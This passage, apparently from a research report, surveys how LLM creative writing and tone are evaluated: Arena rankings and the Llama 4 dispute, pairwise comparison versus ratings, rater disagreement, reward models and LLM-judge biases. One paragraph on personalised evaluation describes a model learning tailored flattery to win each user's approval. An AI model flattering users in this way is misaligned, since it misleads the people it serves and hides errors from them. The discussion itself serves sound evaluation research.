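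The shop can safely adjust for features that have nothing to do with warmth, such as bold text. For other features, such as length, an experiment is better than a regression. An editor could cut the new model's letters to the length of the old ones while keeping the apology, and readers could compare the two sets again. If the new letters still win, length was not the whole reason. Both LMSYS and Zilinskas and colleagues say their results are observational and that experiments would be needed to settle the question.

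### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the site, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the publicly released model. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that when they tried the public version, it lacked the expressive style and emoji of the version in the Arena votes. The site's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the public version to the site and promised stricter rules, according to a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

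The voters may really have preferred the lively answers, but the ranking was for a model that people could not download. The votes also came from single encounters, and someone who enjoys an emoji-filled answer once may tire of the style after a week.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem was wider. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 release, and said that the site let a few favoured companies test many versions and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the site. To show how picking the best score could help a company, they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

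Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose between noisy scores will choose the higher one. Arena also said that any company could test several variants and that the policy had been public since March 2024.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage but about 50 points from 20 variants in another, and these can't both be right. The operators said the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

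The answer depends on how much the variants differ. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a margin of error of 20 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. That excess is luck, and it disappears as new votes come in. If the variants do differ, the company finds the one that Arena's voters like best, and its lead will last as new votes come in. That lead may come from better answers or from a style that wins quick comparisons, which was the worry about the experimental Llama 4.

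Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the current rules, last updated on 30 April 2026:

- A company may test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, and Arena gives it the results privately.
- A score needs at least 1,000 votes. If some came from before the model's release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.
- For a model that appears on Arena before its general release, the company must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If it turns out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.
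- Arena keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

The rule about identical versions addresses the Llama 4 case directly. New votes reduce the benefit of a lucky score. But Arena has not adopted two of Singh and colleagues' main proposals, which were to publish the scores of all private variants and to set a fixed limit on their number.

### The creative-writing ranking in November 2026

On 22 November 2026, Arena's creative-writing ranking covered 425 models and about 1.5 million votes. The table shows the top five and the model in 15th place. The win rates come from the Elo formula and do not include any adjustment for style.

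| Rank | Model | Score | Expected win rate of Claude Fable 5.2 against it | Typical cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,525 | – | $0.24 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,521 | 50.6% | $0.03 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,518 | 51.0% | $0.08 |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,518 | 51.0% | $0.05 |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,504 | 53.0% | $0.08 |
| 15 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,482 | 56.2% | $0.06 |

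The overview gives no margins of error, but a four-point lead implies that the top model should win only about 50.6% of direct comparisons with the second. Distinguishing that from 50% would take about 29,000 votes between the two. Even the model in 15th place should win more than four in ten comparisons against the leader. A user choosing a model for stories could reasonably ignore the order of the top four and consider the price, or try each of them on a few requests. The public version of Llama 4 Maverick was in 237th place, although many of the models above it are much newer.

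### Comparisons or ratings

The case for ratings over comparisons is partly practical. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues tried several methods on eight texts by four models. Some participants rated each text separately, while others compared all 28 possible pairs. From a pilot study, Popp and colleagues estimated that detecting the differences between the texts would take 13 participants and €69 with ratings, but 187 participants and €2,297 with comparisons. Three of the five people they interviewed about comparisons found the task tedious or exhausting, and some had begun to skim.

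Those figures probably exaggerate the general advantage of ratings. Popp and colleagues chose a good and a bad text from each model, and large differences are easy to see on a rating scale. They also asked about honesty and comprehensibility, not creativity or tone. Comparing every pair is unnecessary, since the Bradley–Terry model can use an incomplete set. All the methods still ranked GPT-4 first and Mistral last, so the cheaper one would have identified the best and worst models just as well.

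Other evidence favours comparisons. Karpinska and colleagues found that online workers did a better job of judging a model's stories when they saw a human story beside them, though the workers were still giving scores. Holter and colleagues found that sorting descriptions tracked the intended softness slightly better than rating them did.

Thurstone's assumptions help explain why the results vary. Suppose the new letters are 0.3 points warmer on average, and each reader's impression of a letter varies by a standard deviation of 1 point. Readers also differ in strictness by a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For the 95% margin of error to be no larger than the difference between the models, the shop would need:

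| Method | Readers needed |
|---|---|
| Each reader scores one letter | 278 for each model |
| Each reader sees two letters and picks the warmer | 136 |
| Each reader scores two letters, one from each model | 86 |

Asking each reader to choose between two letters is better than having different readers rate each one, because it removes the effect of some readers being stricter than others. Having the same reader score both letters also removes this effect, and the scores show which letter the reader preferred and by how much. This advantage depends on readers using the scale carefully. If most of them give both letters a 5, a forced choice may reveal a difference that the scores miss.

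For the shop, the best plan is probably to show readers two letters about the same lost parcel, ask which is warmer, and then ask them to score each letter against the anchor texts. The choice can reveal a small improvement, and the scores show whether either letter is warm enough to send.

Forced choices are riskier with LLM judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering and asked again. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons, but only about 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately.

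In another experiment, a program had confirmed that both answers in each pair followed all the formatting instructions, so a tie was the right verdict. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge, but they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, even though the prompt allowed ties. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Each model's average scores for the two sets of answers differed by less than 0.4 on a ten-point scale, yet both models still chose winners and often changed their choice when asked again.

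Tripathi and colleagues' result is most convincing where a program had confirmed that the answers were equally good. It is harder to apply to tone. Assertiveness is irrelevant to whether an answer has three paragraphs, but if the shop asks which letter sounds more confident, a judge is correct to switch to the more assertive one.

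## When raters disagree: error or difference in taste

Suppose three customers read a warm letter and a plain one about the same lost parcel, and two of them would rather receive the warm one. Researchers usually record the warm letter as the winner and treat the third customer's choice as noise. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. The raters disagree, so at least one of them has made a mistake.
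2. Raters make different mistakes, so the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them.
3. The majority's answer can therefore stand for everyone's.

Taking the majority vote works if the question has a right answer, such as whether a letter gives the delivery date. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority of three will be right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. Voting works less well if most raters share a bias.

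If the third customer just likes plain letters, step 1 is false, because neither side of the disagreement is mistaken. Adding raters then makes the result look more certain, but no more accurate for that customer. Suppose 60% of all customers prefer the warm letter. In a random sample of 101 customers, most would prefer the warm letter about 98% of the time, even though 40% of all customers prefer the plain one.

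### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | If the same person judges again | What reduces the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater clicks without reading | The answer often changes | Shorter tasks and attention checks |
| An unclear question | "Better" means friendlier to one rater and more informative to another | The answer usually stays the same | A more exact question |
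| A text that supports several answers | "We are watching it like anxious parents" could be affectionate or sarcastic | The answer may change | Letting raters mark both readings |
| A stable difference in taste | One customer likes jokes in an apology and another hates them | The answer usually stays the same | Nothing, short of choosing raters who are alike |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets used to train reward models, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. They recovered the individual annotators' choices, including those that the published HelpSteer2 omits because of high disagreement. Annotators preferred opposite answers in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs.

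The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by likely cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample, and unclear requests contributed to about a fifth in each. Taste in creative writing contributed to 14% and 22%, respectively, as when annotators had to choose between two recipes for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Errors in the answers, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently, contributed to 14% and 24%.

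Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. They may well be right, but their method can't establish this because none of their categories covers inattentive raters. Most pairs of answers differ in length, so a careless click could easily be mistaken for a preference about length.

### How to tell the causes apart

The simplest test for carelessness is to show people the same pair of letters again, after a delay and in the opposite order. Two equally careful people with the same taste should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier answers. If customers repeat their own choices 85% of the time but match one another's only 60% of the time, the gap must come from differences in taste or in how they understand the question, not from carelessness.

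*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a small test of this kind, in which people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair a second time, they repeated their exact rating for similarity of meaning in 19 of 24 cases and for overall similarity in 16 of 24. The test also included pairs of identical answers, which received the top score in 46 of 48 ratings. The raters were clearly paying attention, yet they changed between a fifth and a third of their ratings on repeated pairs, usually by a small amount.

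People can also change an answer because they have read the text differently. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the myths in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The study had only one reader, but this result is what one would expect if the myths support several readings.

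How annotators read can also help explain why they disagree. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed more often went back and forth between the two answers. Going back and forth may indicate a close choice, so a researcher shouldn't assume that every annotator who disagrees has rushed.

The shop can test whether an unclear question is causing the disagreement by making the question more specific and seeing whether the disagreement shrinks. "Which letter would you rather receive if you were waiting for a birthday present?" is clearer than "Which letter is better?" and still lets the customer decide.

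If a text supports several answers, raters can mark every one they find reasonable. Suppose one rater calls a line about anxious parents affectionate and another calls it sarcastic, on a form that allows only one answer. If both raters tick both boxes when the form allows it, they never disagreed, and each had left out half of their answer because the first form had no room for it.

A statistical model can separate the remaining differences if the same people rate the same letters more than once:

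rating = overall average + letter effect + rater effect + rater-by-letter effect + error

The letter effect is how much raters like a letter on average, and the rater effect is how generous a rater is. The rater-by-letter effect is how much one rater likes one letter, more or less than those two effects predict. Suppose Carla gives the warm letter 6 and the plain letter 2, while Dan gives them 2 and 6. Both letters average 4, and so do both raters, so the whole difference is a rater-by-letter effect. If each rater scores each letter only once, that effect could be error. If Carla and Dan give the same scores a month later, it is probably taste, provided they understood the question the same way.

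A rater effect can be a habit in how someone fills in a form. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, and one of them chose "neutral" more often than the rest. Rater-by-text effects can be harder to predict. *Who and What?* (2026) attributes much of the variation in its labels to individual reactions to particular texts, and less to the annotators' characteristics or the texts alone. A rater's age and education may therefore be little help in predicting whether they will like a particular joke.

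### A population split 60 to 40

Suppose 60% of the shop's customers always prefer the warm letter and 40% always prefer the plain one. A model that writes warm letters will win 60% of comparisons, which gives it a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.6 / 0.4), or about 70 Elo points. If instead every customer has the same mild preference and picks the warm letter 60% of the time, the lead is also about 70 points.

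The two populations need different treatment. If everyone mildly prefers warmth, the shop should send everyone the warm letter. If customers are divided, doing so gives 40% of them a letter they never want. The shop could instead please everyone by sending each group the letter it prefers.

More voters won't reveal the difference if each votes only once. The shop has to ask each customer several times. With ten comparisons each, the results would look like this:

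| Times a customer picks the warm letter | Divided customers | Customers with a mild preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.01% |
| 1–4 | 0% | 17% |
| 5–7 | 0% | 67% |
| 8–9 | 0% | 16% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |

Inter-rater agreement doesn't distinguish a divided population from customers with a mild preference either. Two randomly chosen customers from the divided population agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), which is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero. The result is the same for customers with a mild preference. A researcher who discards data with a low kappa would throw away the choices of perfectly consistent customers.

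Training makes the problem worse. If raters choose the warm letter 60% of the time, a reward model trained on those choices gives it a slightly higher score, and a language model trained to get the highest score may then write only warm letters.

### Reports that show a division

Reporting the full distribution, as in the table, gives readers the most information. For ratings, this means publishing how many people gave each score as well as the average.

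Results by group can also show a division, but only if the groups differ in taste. If 60% of customers under 35 want warmth, and so do 60% of older customers, separate results by age will show the same lead for warmth in both groups.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) found that model rankings varied more with raters' age than with their politics or ethnicity. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two anonymous models at once and compared them. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. These shifts may overstate the differences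 in taste, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so small differences in score could change their order.

Another option is to name a set of winners. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each model a probability, chosen so that the mixture does as well as possible in the group where it does worst. When they treated Arena's voters as one population, the method picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they divided the votes into four groups by language, it picked a mixture of four models.

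For the shop's divided customers, the mixture would be half warm letters and half plain ones. Against a rival that always sends the letter a group prefers, it would lose half the time and draw half the time. Counting a draw as half a win, it would score 25% in either group, whereas sending only warm letters would score 0% among customers who want plain ones. But if the shop sent letters at random, half of all customers would get the wrong one, compared with 40% now. The set of winners is more useful as a shortlist for customers to choose from.

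A per-person model keeps the most detail because it estimates each reader's preferences separately. Researchers can then look for readers with similar preferences without deciding in advance which groups matter.

### What different readers value

*The Reader is the Metric* takes this approach. Its researchers combined five datasets, totaling 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of themes and changes in emotion. For each reader, they trained a separate model to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, then recorded how much the model relied on each feature. They grouped readers whose models relied on similar features.

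The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly ordinary readers, gave more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other, mostly critics and writers, gave more weight to themes, rhythm and emotional change. The researchers use this division to explain why raters prefer AI stories in some studies but not in others. In one dataset, business students preferred the AI text in 58% of comparisons. In another, experts compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker* and preferred the AI text in only 2%.

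Differences between readers may not fully explain the division, though, because the critics and the ordinary readers judged different stories, by different people and models, and scored them on different forms. If all the stories in a dataset have similar themes, a model of a reader's preferences can't rely on theme, however much that reader cares about it. Both groups would have to read the same texts to separate the effect of the readers from that of the stories.

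Chakrabarty and colleagues did this in their experiment with imitations of well-known authors. The 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between the human and AI passages, with three writers and about 20 general readers judging each pair. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the AI passages' odds of winning divided by the human passages' odds, which makes the preferences look stronger than they are. A ratio of 1.87, for example, corresponds to an AI win rate of 58%. The table converts their results for writing quality into win rates.

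| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's win rate when the models had only instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| AI's win rate after further training on the author's books | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement (kappa) before the further training | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Agreement (kappa) after it | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The two groups initially preferred different passages, so whether people or models wrote better depended on which group was judging. After the further training, both groups preferred the AI passages. This suggests that the writers had objected to something in the earlier AI passages that training could remove, and clichés explained part of the effect.

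The general readers' low agreement is harder to interpret. They weren't all choosing at random, since the AI passages would then have won about half the time even after the further training. But their tastes may have varied, or some may have read carelessly, and only repeat judgments could show how much each contributed to the disagreement.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the reasons people gave in what seems to be an earlier stage of the same experiment, with 131 general readers. General readers often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. The writers gave longer reasons, quoted the text more often, and discussed the narrator's point of view and the imagery. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although Wallace is famous for long sentences. That complaint would be an error if the question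 were about resemblance to Wallace, but a good reason if it were about which passage the reader enjoyed more.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon also show how majority voting can make a group look more united than it is. Before the further training, the human passage won 83% of the time by majority vote among the three writers on each pair, but only about 73% when each writer's choice was counted separately.

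### Arena votes without a shared criterion

Even people who vote on the same website may want opposite things. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,794 Arena votes on creative and everyday requests that did not depend on technical accuracy. Voters chose a winner 79% of the time. Yet when two other people checked 50 of the pairs, they found both answers acceptable more than 92% of the time, so most votes were choices between two decent answers.

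Jia and colleagues looked for a shared criterion by having GPT-4o suggest what a person who preferred each answer in a pair might value. They then sorted all these criteria into two clusters by meaning. If voters had shared a standard, the criteria for winning answers should have fallen into one cluster and those for losing answers into the other. The match between the clusters and the votes had an adjusted Rand index of 0.001, no better than chance. For example, some voters wanted detail, while others wanted brevity.

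The result rules out a single criterion that decides most votes, but not weaker tendencies. If 55% of voters preferred longer answers, this test would probably miss it. Seven reward models picked the winners with average accuracies of 60% to 69%, so voters must have shared some tendencies. The voters' reasons are also GPT-4o's guesses, which may be wrong.

Jia and colleagues then built a leaderboard that lets users state their own criterion. A small reward model takes that criterion and two answers, and picks the answer that fits the criterion better. Among twelve models, DeepSeek-R1 came first for detailed analysis and last for concise answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first for concise answers and last for detailed analysis. An overall ranking would not help a user who cared about only one of these criteria.

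The reward model was about 97% accurate at matching criteria to answers, but GPT-4o had been given both answers when it wrote each criterion. The result therefore shows that the reward model can recognise which answer a description fits, but not that a user who asks for "a creative and inspiring narrative tone" will like the models it ranks highest.

### Reward models on divided preferences

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, which can't represent disagreement among raters. But when raters are split between two answers, the model should at least give both answers similar scores.

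Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often clearly favor one answer even when annotators disagree. They trained one reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. When annotators agreed on the better answer, the model's scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points. When annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the scores still differed by an average of 1.34 points. Training on each annotator's scores instead of the combined scores did not solve the problem. The LLM judge they tested also named a winner about as often when annotators were divided as when they agreed.

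In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) found a related weakness in a popular reward model. They showed three people 150 pairs of answers and asked how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, so raters could predict a split even if they had a clear favourite themselves. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the request had one correct answer, but at only 0.57 when it had several. Because only three people made the estimates, they are a rough guide to what a larger group would choose.

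Their remedy is to train the reward model to prefer an answer less strongly when opinion seems divided. They had Llama 3 choose between the answers ten times and calculated a margin:

margin = |votes for A − 5| / 5

A vote of ten to nil gives a margin of 1, and a vote of six to four gives 0.2. Training then requires a larger difference in scores for the first pair than for the second. This raised the correlation on requests with several good answers from 0.57 to 0.63. The gain is modest, perhaps because ten votes from one model are a poor substitute for votes from ten people.

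Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts the distribution of scores, meaning the share of readers who will give each one. Suppose every reader gives one letter 3 out of 5, while half give another letter 1 and half give it 5. Both letters average 3, but multiplying the predicted shares for 1 and 5 gives 0 for the first letter and 0.25 for the second, which marks the second as divisive.

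On HelpSteer2, this method ranked a pair that divided raters as more divisive than one that didn't 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ordinary reward models scored slightly below 50%. The method is still wrong too often to predict which individual letters will divide customers, but a developer could use it to choose which letters to show to more people.

### Whose judgments to use

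Experts notice faults that other readers miss, and they can explain them to a developer. They also agree with each other more, although this may be partly because they have learned to admire the same things. The writers in the imitation experiment had similar training, and all were between 25 and 35. Experts also don't always apply their own standards. One of the writers later admitted to looking "primarily for just readability".

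The shop cares most about its customers, so it should ask them whether a letter is warm or funny. A prize-winning novelist can't decide for a customer that a joke is funny. But customers are poor judges of anything they can't see. They may love a letter without knowing that it gives the wrong delivery date, and the shop won't hear from customers who gave up on it after an earlier letter.

A company whose model serves the general public has more reason to use a representative sample. Petrova and colleagues recruited people from 22 demographic groups and weighted the results to match census data, so that groups who rarely vote on sites such as Arena were still represented. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants, so they have an interest in the method's success. The weighting corrects only for age, ethnicity and politics, so if people who enjoy online surveys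 like chattier answers, the results will still favour chatty models.

Even a perfect sample describes the public rather than the shop's customers. If the shop sells spare parts to mechanics, relying on a national average could lead it to send warm letters to people who only want a delivery date.

### The costs of evaluating for each person

Personalised evaluation avoids choosing one group to speak for everyone, but it needs a lot of data from each person. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for 115 Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. The users' personal rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.43 using Elo scores, but only 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that the overall ranking fails most users.

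Much of the gap could be noise. Users asked an average of 59 different questions each, and there were 20 models, so each model appeared in about six comparisons per user. Suppose every user had the same taste, and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 Elo points. The scores calculated from one user's votes would then have a standard error of about 140 points, and would correlate with the true scores at about 0.6. Many users voted less often than average, which would lower the correlation further.

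The Bradley–Terry result is even less reliable, because a model that wins all of its few comparisons has no finite best-fitting strength. A better test would split each user's votes in half and check whether one half predicts the other better than the overall ranking does.

Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's ranking from the topics and style of their questions. For Elo scores, the error was 35% lower than when they predicted the average ranking for everyone. However, they tested the predictor on only 18 users and chose its design based on results from the same 18, so the improvement would probably be smaller for new users.

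Personalisation also makes flattery harder to detect. If a developer scores a model by each user's approval, the model may learn to praise one user for being clever and tell another that their boss is wrong, and both would rate it highly. Many people received the same sort of flattery from GPT-4o and could compare responses, but flattery tailored to each user would be less obvious. A personalised test therefore still needs common checks for accuracy and sycophancy that users' preferences can't override.

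Learning individual preferences can also reduce privacy. Jia and colleagues point out that a full personal ranking would require a user to compare dozens of models on hundreds of their own requests, which could reveal a great deal about them. The profiles that Gârbacea and colleagues built from a public dataset already describe one user's interest in history and government and another's blunt writing. A company would have to keep records of a person's bad news to learn what tone they like after receiving it.

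The shop only has to know whether each customer wants a warm letter or a plain one, so it doesn't need to rank 20 models for each of them. If customers choose the kind they usually prefer in 80% of comparisons, the majority of three comparisons will identify that preference for 90% of them. Asking "Would you like our messages short or friendly?" and storing the one-word answer may be simpler still. Customers should be able to change that answer, since someone who enjoys a joke about a late pair of socks may not want one about a late birthday present.

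## Language models as judges of creativity and tone

The shop would need weeks to ask its customers about every letter a new model drafts, but an LLM judge can compare thousands of letters in an hour. The shop then needs to know whether the judge's verdicts match what customers would have said, which is hard to check when customers disagree with one another.

### Setting up a judge

An LLM judge needs the same briefing as a human rater: the attribute, the reader and the occasion. For warmth, the shop might write:

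> A customer's birthday present has gone missing in the post. Which of these two letters would sound warmer to that customer? First describe how each letter treats the customer. Then answer A, B or "equally warm".

Each part of the set-up reduces one kind of error and leaves others in place.

| Step | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Name one attribute and the intended reader | The judge rates overall quality instead | The judge may apply "warm" differently from customers |
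| Compare two letters, or compare each letter with a fixed reference | Nearly every letter gets a high score | The verdict depends on the other letter |
| Show each pair in both orders | The judge favours the first or second letter | The judge favours long letters |
| Repeat the request and average the answers | Verdicts vary from run to run | Any mistake the judge makes every time |
| Add some pairs with an obvious answer | The judge can't do the task at all | Mistakes on close pairs |

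Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect how a model judges stories. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes an obvious-answer check in which each judge compared an intact story with a shuffled one and had to prefer the intact one at least 80% of the time. In a pilot, the check worked when the prompt asked for the "better" story but failed when it asked for the more "creative" one. A shuffled story is more unusual, so a judge that treats "creative" as "unexpected" may have had reason to choose it.

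### Predicting which story Reddit readers liked

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of judges on creative writing. It uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where readers upvote the stories they like, which Tutone and colleagues also used. LitBench has 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the judge must pick the one with more upvotes.

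Raw upvotes would make a poor answer key, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs:

- Every story has at least 10 upvotes, and the winner's lead is at least a quarter of its own total.
- The winner is the newer story. An older one might have more upvotes only because it had longer to collect them.
- Winners are longer than losers about as often as they are shorter. Before this step, the winner was longer in 65% of pairs, so a judge could have scored 65% just by choosing the longer story.
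- The test stories date from 2023 or later and the training stories from before 2023.

The best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner in 73% of the test pairs. Other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek scored around 70%, and small open models scored 56% to 60%. Fein and colleagues then trained two kinds of reward model on the Reddit pairs, and both reached 78% with no more than 8 billion parameters. With 2,480 test pairs, the margin of error is less than two points, so the advantage over Claude is real. Training a reward model to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

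An upvote shows that a reader liked a story, but not that they compared it with the other story in the pair or even saw the other one. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. For example, one prompt asked for a twist in 50 words or fewer, and in the winning story a singer hears thunderous applause, then reaches for the shampoo. Reddit readers evidently enjoy such surprises, but a judge trained on their votes may undervalue a quiet story, and the votes don't show what comforts a customer.

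The trained judge also did much worse on new material. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 online workers compared each pair, they chose the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. With 10 to 13 workers per pair, the margin of error is at least four points, so this result is only just distinguishable from guessing, although Fein and colleagues present it as validation. A developer who used this reward model to choose the best of 64 drafts would gain little that readers noticed.

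### Newer judges

Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and developers have released many stronger models since. The 2026 results suggest that models' ability to judge style has improved much less than their other abilities. GPT-5.2 and other judges scored low on WritingPreferenceBench, for example. Modarres and colleagues had models compare short Persian literary texts on the same topic. GPT-5's choices correlated with people's at 0.55 for elaboration but only 0.19 for creativity, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlations were almost the same, at 0.57 and 0.18.

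Agreement was higher for the originality of research proposals. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about 72% of the time. That estimate comes from about 60 comparisons, so the true figure could be from about 60% to 83%.

*DSArena* (2026) tested more recent judges, but on reports written by data-analysis agents. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro each matched 66% to 67% of 500 human votes. People gave more weight to visual clarity and presentation, while the judges gave more to statistical justification. Replacing the human votes with a judge's changed the ranking of the agents, so the disagreements did not cancel out.

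None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Those models may be better judges, but their skill at writing or mathematics isn't evidence that they are.

### How large the biases are

Position bias can be large enough to decide most verdicts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to choose a winner each time. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in as many as 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Verdicts on two stories of similar quality may be even more susceptible, because a weak preference is easier to reverse.

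The direction of the bias depends on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first for only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed almost no overall preference for either position. The shop therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to run each pair in both orders. Researchers now do this routinely on LitBench. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, judges each of the 2,480 test pairs in both orders and averages the accuracy over the 4,960 verdicts.

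Single scores also have a position bias, because the prompt lists the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that shuffling the list removed the bias but clearly improved agreement with people in only 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Shuffling helped when the judge's original bias was strong.

LitBench directly measures length bias in creative writing. When Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model without balancing story lengths, it usually scored the longer story higher, and its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 70%.

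Judges may also favour writing that resembles their own, although the evidence suggests they prefer certain kinds of AI prose more than a particular company's models. Tutone and colleagues' judge was a Llama model but gave top marks to stories by GPT-5.2 and Claude. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that LLM judges strongly favoured stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Most of those judges were older than reasoning models, so they can't have learned the preference from such models' output. The preference may come from sensitivity to surface features such as sentence length.

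*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) found little bias towards a judge's own family of models when Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol checked answers to puzzles. With a clear reference answer, no judge favoured its own family by as much as one percentage point. With an earlier, fragmentary reference, Opus 4.8 favoured its own family by 1.4 points. Vague criteria seem to leave room for favouritism, and criteria for warmth are far vaguer than a fragmentary puzzle answer.

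Judges that see one text at a time tend to give too many texts the top score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate good and bad answers to general requests. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the better answer a higher score in 50% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in 42%. With a ten-point scale, ties fell to 27% of pairs.

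Girrbach and colleagues' remedy is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose a judge would give two letters 4 out of 5 each. For the first letter, the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "4" and 0.3 to "5", so the weighted score is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3. For the second, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the score is 4.1. This breaks the tie. It also removes the need to repeat the request, because the same text always gets the same probabilities. The method raised average accuracy by up to five points, but it only works with models whose probabilities are available.

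Another remedy is to give the judge a reference text. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, reused the 14 yes-or-no tests for stories. For each test, they asked the judge to analyse how a story compared with the original *New Yorker* story, from significantly better to significantly worse, and ran the comparison in both orders. Claude 3.5's agreement with experts on which of two stories was better rose from 64% to 75%. They had chosen the pass mark using the same stories, which inflates the result, but with the same settings another model improved from 72% to 78% on a second set. References worked best when they were good but not far above the texts under test. If the shop compared every letter with one by a celebrated novelist, the judge might rate them all "significantly worse".

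### Consistent but wrong

An LLM judge, like any measure, can be reliable without being valid. If a judge asked to pick the warmer of two letters always picks the longer one, its verdicts will be perfectly consistent but wrong whenever the shorter letter is warmer.

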